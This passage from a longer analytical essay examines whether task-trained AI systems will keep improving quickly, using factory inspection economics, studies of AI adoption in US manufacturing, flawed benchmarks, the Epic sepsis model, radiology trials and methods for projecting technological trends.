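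Wider use is less likely to bring rapid improvement when customers are satisfied with modest accuracy. A factory that is content with 80 per cent accuracy has no reason to pay its supplier for 95, even if the supplier knows how to achieve it. A thousand such factories might buy the system and still provide little money for making it more accurate.

### When one system pays for itself

Suppose an inspection system costs $300,000 to build and $20,000 a year to maintain, lasts five years, and saves $40,000 a year on each production line. Its total cost over those five years is $400,000, no matter how many lines it serves.

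| Production lines | Savings over five years | Result at a build cost of $300,000 | Result at a build cost of $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $200,000 | Loses $200,000 | Gains $25,000 |
| Two | $400,000 | Breaks even | Gains $225,000 |
| Three | $600,000 | Gains $200,000 | Gains $425,000 |

Cutting the build cost to a quarter lets a factory with one line afford the system. But upkeep now makes up $100,000 of the $175,000 total, so further cuts in the build cost help less. The first cut lowers the total by 56 per cent, and a second cut of the same proportion would lower it by only 32 per cent. Even if building the system cost nothing, a line that saved less than $20,000 a year would not cover the upkeep of its own system. For new applications to keep appearing at the same pace, upkeep has to become cheaper too.

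The example assumes that the system lasts five years, but it may not last that long. In October 2026, Han Chen, who heads the engineering company ABB's robotics business in China, warned that if a manufacturer ties its production to one version of a model, that version may be superseded before the investment is recovered, according to *智能制造下半场，物理AI离接管工厂还有多远？* (金, 2026). In the example, a factory with three lines saves $100,000 a year after upkeep and needs three years to recover the build cost. If it had to replace the system after two years, it would lose $100,000.

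A better model does not by itself stop the old one from working, so a factory can often keep what it has. The risk is greater when a developer withdraws a model the factory uses over the internet, or when the new version needs new equipment and more testing. Han said the industry was responding by building AI into established robot programming platforms, which can stay compatible as models change, and by starting with jobs such as warehouse handling and driving screws.

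Rapid improvement can also give a factory a reason to wait. Suppose the factory with three lines expects the build cost to halve within a year. If it builds now, it gains $200,000 over the next five years. If it waits a year, it gets only four years of savings in that time, worth $400,000 after upkeep, but it pays $150,000 for the system, so it gains $250,000 and has a system with a year of life left. The faster costs fall, the more sense it makes to wait, so rapid progress may slow installation for a time.

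Han also said that a robot slower than a person has no practical value in production and is useful at most for research and collecting data. That is right for an assembly line, where one slow step holds up all the others, but too strict for work that can continue overnight. A robot that sorts returned parts at 60 per cent of a worker's speed for three shifts sorts 1.8 times as many as one worker does in a single shift. Whether that pays depends on the cost of the robot and how often someone has to help it.

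### Using AI to build more systems

Defenders of the fourth premise can reply that AI also lowers the cost of building AI systems. K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the main theoretical account of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He divides AI development into tasks such as designing, training and testing systems, and argues that machines can take over more and more of them. The result would be a growing range of specialised services, including services that could develop new ones on demand, so no single machine would need to do everything.

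In Drexler's account, the number of engineers would no longer limit the supply of applications. Automating each new task might still be worth little, but a system to do it would also cost very little to develop. This is a much better argument for continued growth than pointing to the tasks that machines don't yet do, because it explains why tasks not worth automating last year might be worth automating next year.

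Cheaper development would make more applications worth building, but how many depends on how much of the total cost is development. For vision, sensitivity tests by Svanberg and colleagues suggest that if AI did four-fifths of the engineering at no charge, the share of pay worth automating would rise from roughly 23 per cent to at most 33. Firms would still have to pay for data and would still be too small to spread the remaining costs. Cheaper computing would make even less difference. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, but this does not remove the cost of labelling photographs of valves or fixing a lamp above the line.

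Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are the obvious candidates for Drexler's development services. Chen Shiyi, president of the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, said at a forum reported by 金 that AI can greatly speed up the writing of engineering code. He also warned that the code may be wrong or numerically unstable, and is hard to reproduce because it varies with the wording of the request, the model and chance. He gave no measurements. If he is right, coding agents will save less than their speed suggests, because an engineer has to check code that controls a machine before anyone runs it.

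Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that the savings vary by stage of the work. Siemens says that artificial images shorten the preparation for circuit board inspection, but the general models tested in *EngiWorld* did badly at computer-aided manufacturing. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for applications that are entirely software. An invoice reader needs no camera, lamp or safety test, so a coding agent could do most of the work of building one for a small firm. Most of the work at the valve factory was installation and testing, which a coding agent would shorten much less.

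### What happened in American factories

These calculations assume that savings begin as soon as the system is installed, but a large study of US manufacturers found that productivity tended to fall first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on a survey that asked factory managers how they used AI in 2021, in functions such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. They combined each factory's answers into an index of AI use and compared it with the factory's productivity, or its output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs.

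Among factories similar in size, industry, equipment and management, those one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33 per cent less productive. (A standard deviation measures how widely factories differ from the average.) The true loss may be larger, because well-run factories are more likely to adopt new technology and would probably be more productive anyway.

To deal with this problem, McElheran and colleagues looked for something that affected AI use but had no other effect on productivity. They chose whether managers said a lack of AI expertise was a barrier to using it. Factories without this barrier used more AI, and the comparison implied that a one standard deviation increase in AI use lowered productivity by about 44 per cent. An April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the loss at around 60 percentage points. The difference seems to come mainly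 from how the two versions convert a logarithmic estimate into a percentage.

The 44 per cent figure applies only to the factories whose decision to adopt depended on having the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample. McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. Many of these factories belonged to larger firms but were behind in digitising their own information, so they may have had poor data. The method may also be unreliable, because a manager who has never seriously considered AI may not notice a lack of expertise. The estimate is better evidence that some factories had large losses than of how large those losses were.

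A third comparison, of manufacturing firms with their own earlier results between 2012 and 2017, showed a loss of around 2 per cent. Comparing firms with themselves avoids mistaking differences in how good the firms are for effects of AI, although it can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. All three comparisons point to an initial loss, and the two that cover a broad range of factories suggest it is small.

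As part of this disruption, factories in the survey that used more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. Productivity losses were concentrated in older factories, which tended to abandon practices such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. Abandoning these practices could explain about half of those factories' losses.

Firms that had used AI by 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in output per worker. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. The comparison overstates the gains because it includes only firms that survived to 2021. It is unclear how long a typical factory takes to recover its losses.

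Even a small initial loss can determine whether an application is worth building. If each production line in the earlier example lost $50,000 of output in the first year, a factory with two lines would go from breaking even to losing $100,000, and one with three lines would gain $50,000 instead of $200,000. These data do not cover the general models that became popular after 2022. Those models may require less reorganisation in an office, but not necessarily on a production line.

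### Use and returns

Industrial AI was still uncommon in America in 2021. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of about 28,500 factories used any AI that year. The figure fell to about 8 per cent when the researchers accounted for how heavily factories relied on it. Managers most often cited cost as a barrier (43 per cent), followed by difficulty finding a use for AI (28 per cent) and lack of expertise (12 per cent).

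The managers' answers on cost agree with the estimates for vision systems. Their trouble finding a use is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2017 that business imagination was one of the bottlenecks, so some managers may have overlooked good applications. Others may have looked carefully and found nothing worth the money.

By mid-2026 AI was spreading quickly, mainly because of general models. Carollo and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms used AI only lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far, and attributed the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread.

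The 2026 AI100 panel concluded that AI is "not yet paying its way", which fits this evidence. Constantin reports that investment in data centres and chips had by then surpassed earlier booms. According to Smith, the panel also thought this investment was "propping up parts of the U.S. economy" and fuelling fears of a financial bubble.

The verdict counts against any claim that AI has already brought large returns across industry, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular application is worth building. Cloud companies and model developers pay for most of the data centres, while the bracket factory pays only for its camera and its share of the computing. The camera could pay for itself in two years even if the developer of its underlying model lost money. Low early returns could mean that the investments were bad, but a J-curve would produce them even if the investments were sound.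 It will be easier to tell which explanation is right when early adopters have had more time to recover. If developers eventually have to raise their prices to recover their spending, some applications will no longer be profitable.

### Whether the easiest applications came first

Firms usually start with the applications that bring the highest return for the least trouble. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises work by Svanberg and colleagues, predicts that automation will therefore happen in two phases. Firms will first automate the tasks that are worth automating at current costs. The pace will then slow, because the remaining tasks will only be worth automating once costs fall much further or there are new ways of selling AI.

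Whether this would slow progress depends on how many small applications there are. Suppose one task in an industry would save $1 million a year, two would save $500,000 each, four would save $250,000 each, and so on. Each time costs halved, twice as many new tasks would become worth automating as the time before, each saving half as much, so every halving would add another $1 million a year in savings. Each halving would add less than the one before if there were fewer small tasks than this, and more if there were more.

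The estimates for vision are close to the middle case. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise in a straight line. In one simulation, they halved costs every year from 2022, and the share took until 2026 to rise from 23 to 50 per cent, or about 7 points for each halving. If costs took three years to halve, the share would rise by only about 2 points a year. This growth doesn't accelerate, and it stays steady only if costs keep falling at the same rate.

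These figures count only work that people are already paid to do. They leave out tasks that nobody would pay a person to do, such as photographing every bracket from six angles to learn which press is beginning to wear. Svanberg and colleagues cite a survey in which half of AI start-ups said their products helped customers cut labour costs, while 98 per cent said their products enhanced customers' capabilities. If new applications keep adding to the pool of tasks, the easy cases would run out more slowly than they would from a fixed list. But the value of these applications is harder to estimate in advance, because a factory can look up what it pays its inspectors but may have to install the six-angle system to find out what an early warning of wear is worth.

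## Whether better test results mean better work in practice

A factory usually has only test results to judge a system by before installing it. The fifth premise is that better test results mean better work in practice. But a score can rise without any improvement in the work, or barely change when a machine that needed constant attention becomes able to run alone for a day.

### What the last percentage point is worth

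Suppose a robot packs one bracket every ten seconds, and a worker has to step in whenever it fails. A robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time fails about every 17 minutes. At 99.9 per cent it fails every 2.8 hours, and at 99.99 per cent every 28 hours. If each failure takes five minutes to clear, and no two robots fail at the same moment, one worker can keep this many robots running:

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Robots per worker, at most |
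|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds | 1 |
| 90% | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1 |
| 99% | 17 minutes | 4 |
| 99.9% | 2.8 hours | 34 |
| 99.99% | 28 hours | 334 |

A larger gain in the robot's score doesn't necessarily save more labour. If the score rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the factory still needs a worker for every robot. A rise from 99 to 99.99 per cent is less than one point, but it lets one worker look after more than 300 robots instead of four.

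Small tests can miss an improvement in success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9 per cent has about a one in seven chance of making no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, so a perfect result would not prove that it had reached 99.99 per cent. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 consecutive successes, or 83 hours of continuous packing. Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes, one of the larger robot trials of 2026, included 420 attempts.

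Stanford HAI reports that robots succeeded at 89.4 per cent of tasks on a simulated benchmark but only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is not due only to the move from simulation to real homes, and Figure's robots have since reached a 56 per cent success rate on three chores they had practised. General models have a similar problem with reliability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the tasks a model completes 80 per cent of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time.

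### Faulty answers in the test itself

The presses in the bracket factory have sensors that record vibration and temperature. A system that picks out unusual readings could warn of a failing bearing. Researchers have published hundreds of methods for detecting such readings and tested most of them on a few public benchmarks, with data from Yahoo, NASA and other organisations. Wu and Keogh (2020) examined these benchmarks in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* and concluded that much of the apparent progress might be an illusion.

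Wu and Keogh found that many of the problems were trivial, which they defined as solvable with one line of code using only basic operations such as averages and differences. In the Yahoo benchmark, one-line rules could solve 316 of 367 problems, or 86 per cent. That was about as good as most published methods, some of which had a dozen adjustable settings. The comparison is a little unfair to those methods, because Wu and Keogh tuned their rules to each record using the right answers. A factory could not do that for a bearing that has yet to fail. But the result shows that the anomalies were easy to separate from the normal readings, so a high score was no evidence that a method could find subtle ones.

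Many of the labels used to score the methods were also wrong. One popular dataset shows demand for taxis in New York, with five events labelled as unusual. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that should have been labelled, including Independence Day and a large street protest. A method that correctly detected those would have scored worse because they counted as false alarms. Wu and Keogh also traced the anomaly labelled as the New York marathon to the clocks changing on the same day.

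In some records, more than half of the test data was anomalous, although real faults are rare. In others, the anomaly tended to come near the end because machines often run until they break. A program that always picked the last reading would have done well on those records. Wu and Keogh give the example of a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch each night. Detecting only the first night's fault saves ten batches and detecting only the last saves one, but a simple count of detected faults scores both the same.

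The usual way of scoring made this worse. Under a convention called point adjustment, a method that flags at least one reading in a long abnormal stretch gets credit for detecting the whole stretch. An alarm that goes off at random on one reading in 100 has a 99 per cent chance of going off at least once in a stretch of 500 abnormal readings, and would then get credit for detecting all 500.

Wu and Keogh released a replacement collection of datasets and urged researchers to abandon the old ones. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a newer detection method, goes further by dropping point adjustment and using a benchmark with corrected labels. Scores on the new tests are more trustworthy, but they aren't comparable with the old scores. Forecasters therefore can't use them to measure how much the field improved during the 2010s, and they have no long record of progress in machine monitoring.

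### Weak opponents

Even a test with correct answers can mislead if researchers compare a new method only with poor alternatives. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for this problem in recommendation systems, which suggest products or films to customers. They collected all 18 papers from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep learning method for producing a short list of recommendations. They could reproduce the results of only seven using the original code and data.

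They then compared those seven with much simpler methods, such as recommending what customers with similar histories liked, or recommending the most popular items to everybody. Six of the seven deep learning methods often lost to at least one simple method. The seventh beat all the simple methods by 10 to 20 per cent, but did not consistently beat a carefully tuned linear model of a kind that dates from 2011.

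On one dataset of product reviews, the list of popular items included the right product among its first five suggestions for 54 per cent of customers, compared with 42 per cent for the deep learning method. The original paper had not tried this. Another method had appeared to beat simple alternatives by a wide margin on film ratings, but popular films were far more common in its published test set than they would be in a random selection. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues divided the data at random, as the original paper had described, the method did no better than recommending the most popular films to everyone.

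The usual cause was that researchers had adjusted their own methods carefully but left the older ones on poor settings, or had compared a new neural network only with other neural networks. In one pair of methods that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested, the newer network always beat the older one, but in most cases neither beat the best simple method. Researchers who rely on such comparisons can report an improvement every year without ever beating what a company could already do with a simple method.

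*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, found the same pattern in a slightly larger group, where simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 reproducible networks. These results concern academic papers from one period, and large retailers may have had better unpublished systems. Deep learning has clearly overtaken older methods in other fields, such as image recognition. The practical lesson for the bracket factory is to ask which methods a supplier's new camera outperformed. A 20 per cent improvement on last year's network is worth little if a program that compares each bracket with a photograph of a perfect one does just as well.

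### An inspection test that became too easy

The best-known public test of visual inspection is close to the bracket factory's problem. MVTec, a German machine vision software company, released it as a collection of over 5,000 images of fifteen kinds of object and surface. Systems train only on images of defect-free products, then look for defects in new images. This suits factories where defects are too rare to provide many examples.

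A common score for such systems is the AUROC, the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen image of a defective product as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image of a sound one. Guessing scores 50 per cent. By 2025 a method called INP-Former, which reconstructs a sound version of each product and flags whatever it cannot reconstruct, had scored 99.7 per cent. The leading methods were often less than a percentage point apart, and Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, argued that the methods could no longer be meaningfully compared on such small differences, because training results vary by chance.

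A newer, harder test covers eight kinds of product and includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, confirmed INP-Former's score of 99.7 per cent on the old test, then trained it on the new products, where it scored 63.4 per cent. A factory manager who had read only the first figure would have expected an almost perfect inspector, but on these products the method was closer to guessing than to perfection.

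Settings chosen on the old, easy test did not suit the new, hard one either. INP-Former summarises the normal parts of each image in a few patterns. On the old test, performance levelled off beyond four patterns, so its developers settled on six. On the new test, a single pattern gave the best score, 65.8 per cent. Years of work on an easy benchmark can lead developers to adjust their methods to features that real products don't share. *ISP-AD*, which introduces images of printing defects from a factory floor, also criticises most public collections for favouring ideal imaging conditions, which leads people to overestimate how useful the methods would be in industry.

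Systems have improved on the harder test, but unevenly. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for that year's inspection challenge. The challenge uses F1, a stricter score that is high only if a system marks most of the defective area and little of the sound area. The table compares SuperADD with the best 2025 entry on hidden test images. The lighting matches the training images unless the heading says otherwise.

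| Product | Best entry of 2025 | SuperADD, 2026 | SuperADD, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 85.0% | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Glass vials | 44.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 69.7% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Cans | 17.0% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Average of all eight products | 53.8% | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The average rose by 3.6 points in a year, but the score for sheet metal, the material closest to the factory's brackets, fell by 14 points. Roming and colleagues report that their system often misses very thin scratches on metal. The 2026 rules may explain part of the drop, because they required the same settings for every product, while successful entries in 2025 had often adjusted theirs for each one. A factory that makes only brackets can adjust its system to brackets, so the 2025 winner might serve it better than the 2026 winner, despite the latter's higher average.

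The F1 score can also understate how well a system would work in practice. In one example from *SuperADD*, the system found a scratch on a metal sheet but marked only part of it. This lowered its score, although a factory would have rejected the sheet anyway. The score of 0.4 per cent on cans can't be explained this way. A change of lighting was enough to make the system miss almost all the defects on the cans, though people can barely see some of them either.

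### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

In a well-documented case from medicine, a model for predicting sepsis did worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk from those records and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

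Epic had reported an AUROC of 76 to 83 per cent for its sepsis model at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who does not. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 63 per cent. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms. Epic disputed the Michigan study.

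Distribution shift is one likely reason. Hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, which tests they order and how quickly staff enter the results, so a model trained on patterns from a few hospitals may be less accurate at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in outside studies of the model ranged from 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 per cent, the top of Epic's range.

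But a change of hospital does not explain the whole gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical signs. One of them said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise and not useful to patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions to make its predictions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by raising the alarm after the doctor had noticed the problem. Both faults would have made the test misleading even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

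Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), using 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all fine-tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 82 to 92 per cent, against 65 to 84 for the first version, and it was better at every site. Unlike the first version, it did nearly as well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians had started to act.

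This is a clear improvement in a task-trained system at work. It also shows how little a single score reveals about the work. The researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases and counted how many of the flagged patients had sepsis:

| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 82% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 85% | 6.4% | 26% |
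| Emory | 90% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, but its alarms were less often correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. At every site, most of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Over a 12-hour period, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who was about to develop it. The alarm level that caught 60 per cent of cases was a risk score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

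The figures leave out some of the hardest patients. The model cannot make a reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site. They also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Replacing and testing a system can take years, which matters for a forecast of rapid improvement. Epic took four years to replace the first version, and the first large independent test of the second across several health systems came more than three years after that. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 on the second, so any improvement had yet to reach many hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of related models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found outside checks in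 only 27 of the 75 studies it covered.

### Radiology, ten years after a famous forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Radiology seemed ideal for deep learning, since hospitals had large digital archives of scans and reading scans mostly involves recognising patterns.

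In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa writes that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, which made up about three-quarters of all AI medical devices. Clearance allows a company to sell a product, but it doesn't measure how many hospitals use the product or how well it works there.

The best evidence on performance in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to a different procedure, in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. In results published in 2025, this procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and required 44 per cent fewer readings.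 False alarms were about as common under both procedures.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A harder test is how many cancers appear between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. In the final results, published in early 2026, there were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's own standard for showing that the new procedure was no worse. Halving the number of readings for most women had therefore not led to more missed cancers.

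MASAI tested one system within one country's screening programme, and much of the reduction in work came from dropping the second reader. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same system would save much less work there. Results from colonoscopy are less encouraging. Margondai and colleagues describe a randomised trial that found no improvement in detection when AI software highlighted possible growths on the live video.

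They also discuss a study of experienced colonoscopists whose clinics had introduced such software. In procedures without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the introduction, which could mean they had lost some skill. The evidence is weak because the study followed only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If the effect is real, testing the software alone would not reveal this harm.

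Demand for radiologists has grown in the meantime. Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and talk to patients. When reading becomes quicker and cheaper, hospitals may also order more scans.

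Hinton made one forecast about accuracy and another about jobs, though people often cite these figures as proof that AI in radiology has failed. His advice to stop training radiologists was clearly wrong. His forecast about accuracy has held up better, at least for mammograms, which one radiologist with AI now reads as well as two without it. But this doesn't show that a machine alone does better than a radiologist across the full range of scans. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

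Employment is a poor measure of how good a system is, in factories as well as hospitals. If better cameras make inspection so cheap that customers demand it for every part, the number of inspectors could rise even as each does a smaller share of the work.

### Whether general models close the gap

Defenders of the fifth premise can reply that most of these failures are from an earlier period. Newer evaluations use realistic work. In one, professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's output with that of human experts. General models were also trained on a much wider range of material than Epic's first model, so they should do better on unfamiliar cases.

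Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft system, built on general models, that correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, while physicians managed 20 per cent. They object that the physicians were not allowed to look anything up. In the version Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, physicians had reference materials, and the system scored 83 per cent to their 36. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47. The gap is too large for the choice of cases to explain. But the cases were simulations in which every question or test returned a usable answer, whereas in practice patients sometimes forget their symptoms and laboratories sometimes lose samples.

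Evaluations with real patients are still uncommon. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5 per cent used real clinical data. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published the results of one of the largest field trials of a general model, which covered nearly 40,000 patient visits. A version of GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and decisions during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes, though they could ignore the warnings.

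Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. This supports the reply, since nobody had trained the model specifically for Kenyan clinics. The gain was still much smaller than one might expect from tests of medical knowledge, and these clinicians' patients did not later report feeling significantly better than other patients. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit to patients, many of whom had minor illnesses and would have recovered anyway. OpenAI had an interest in the result. Current models are far better than GPT-4o, so a trial today might find a larger benefit.

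How people use a model's advice affects the result as much as the advice itself. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler systems, but the difficulty remains with better ones because a doctor, for example, still has to recognise which warnings to trust. If a model's accuracy improves from 80 to 90 per cent and the doctor overrules it just as often, the patient does not get the full benefit.

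The bracket factory's camera makes thousands of decisions a day and nobody checks most of them, whereas in Nairobi a clinician could catch a bad suggestion before it did harm. A general model that gives good advice 95 times in 100 can help an inspector, but if it worked alone on 10,000 brackets a day, it would make 500 mistakes.

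## How far past rates of improvement can be projected

The forecast that task-trained systems will improve rapidly adds to the five premises the assumption that past rates of improvement will continue. Researchers have tested this assumption on other technologies by projecting old trends forward and comparing the projections with what happened. Their results show roughly how wide a margin of error a projection needs. A forecaster also has to choose which measure to project.

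### A trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simplest kind of projection on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each forecast, they chose a date in the past, calculated the average yearly change in a technology's cost over the previous five years, and assumed that it would continue. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared each with the actual cost.

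Their model is a trend with random shocks. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random amount. The random amounts accumulate, so after a bad year the cost carries on from its new level and does not return to the old line. If each year's shock is independent of the last, the variance of the forecast error (in logarithms) is about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock (the standard deviation of the yearly changes), the horizon τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, τ, accounts for future shocks. The second, τ²/m, accounts for error in the estimated yearly trend, which repeats in every year of the projection. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so a forecaster who uses ten past yearly changes to look ten years ahead risks as much from misjudging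 the trend as from future shocks.

Suppose K is 0.3, the record contains ten yearly changes and the forecast looks five years ahead. The variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/10), or 0.675, and its square root is 0.82. Because these figures are in logarithms, the typical error is a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. If the computing needed to inspect a million brackets costs $1,000 today, and the cost has been halving every two years, the forecast cost in five years is about $177. The actual cost has roughly a one in three chance of being below $78 or above $402.

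A K of 0.3 is realistic for a technology that improves this fast. The cost of laser diodes fell by about 30 per cent a year, with a K of 0.29. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year, with a K of 0.15, which would give a typical error of only 1.5 in the same example. Farmer and Lafond found across their data that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, so forecasts of rapid improvement need wider margins than forecasts of slow improvement.

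In practice the average squared error was about twice what this formula implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. With the correlation between years that best fits the records, the typical error in the bracket example rises from a factor of 2.3 to about 2.9. There was some evidence that progress more than eleven years ahead was slower than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

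Records for industrial AI are much shorter still. If K has to be estimated from the same data as the trend, the method needs more than three yearly changes to give an expected error. MVTec's harder inspection test has results from 2025 and 2026, which give only one yearly change, so a five-year projection from them would be a guess. In that year the average score rose, but the score for sheet metal fell.

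### Why the scale matters

Costs can keep falling by the same percentage for decades, but a success rate can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. It is more sensible to assume that the odds, meaning successes divided by failures, grow at a constant rate. If a robot starts with 1 success for every 99 failures and its odds double every year, it will succeed about 56 per cent of the time after seven years and about 91 per cent after ten.

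| Year | Odds of success | Success rate | Forecast if the rate itself doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 8% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% | 32% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% | 128% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 1,024% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 99 | 99% | 8,192% |

The odds of success double every year, and for the first three years the success rate itself seems to double too. A forecaster who projected that doubling would expect a success rate of 128 per cent in year seven instead of 56. Someone who started watching in year six would see yearly gains of 17, 16, 12 and then 7 percentage points, and might conclude that progress was coming to an end.

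On this curve, the robot takes 13 years to get from 1 to 99 per cent and another seven to reach 99.99 per cent. In the packing example, that last gain of about one point let a single worker look after more than 300 robots.

Early results also can't show where a curve will level off. If a tenth of the robot's attempts were bound to fail, perhaps because its cameras could not see certain objects, its results for the first three years would be almost the same as those in the table. The forecaster would discover the limit only by examining individual failures or waiting until the robot got close to it.

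### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon avoids this ceiling because it measures the length of tasks, which has no upper limit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on each task and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

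A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer whose job fell in the failing third would get nothing from the model, even though its horizon seemed long enough.

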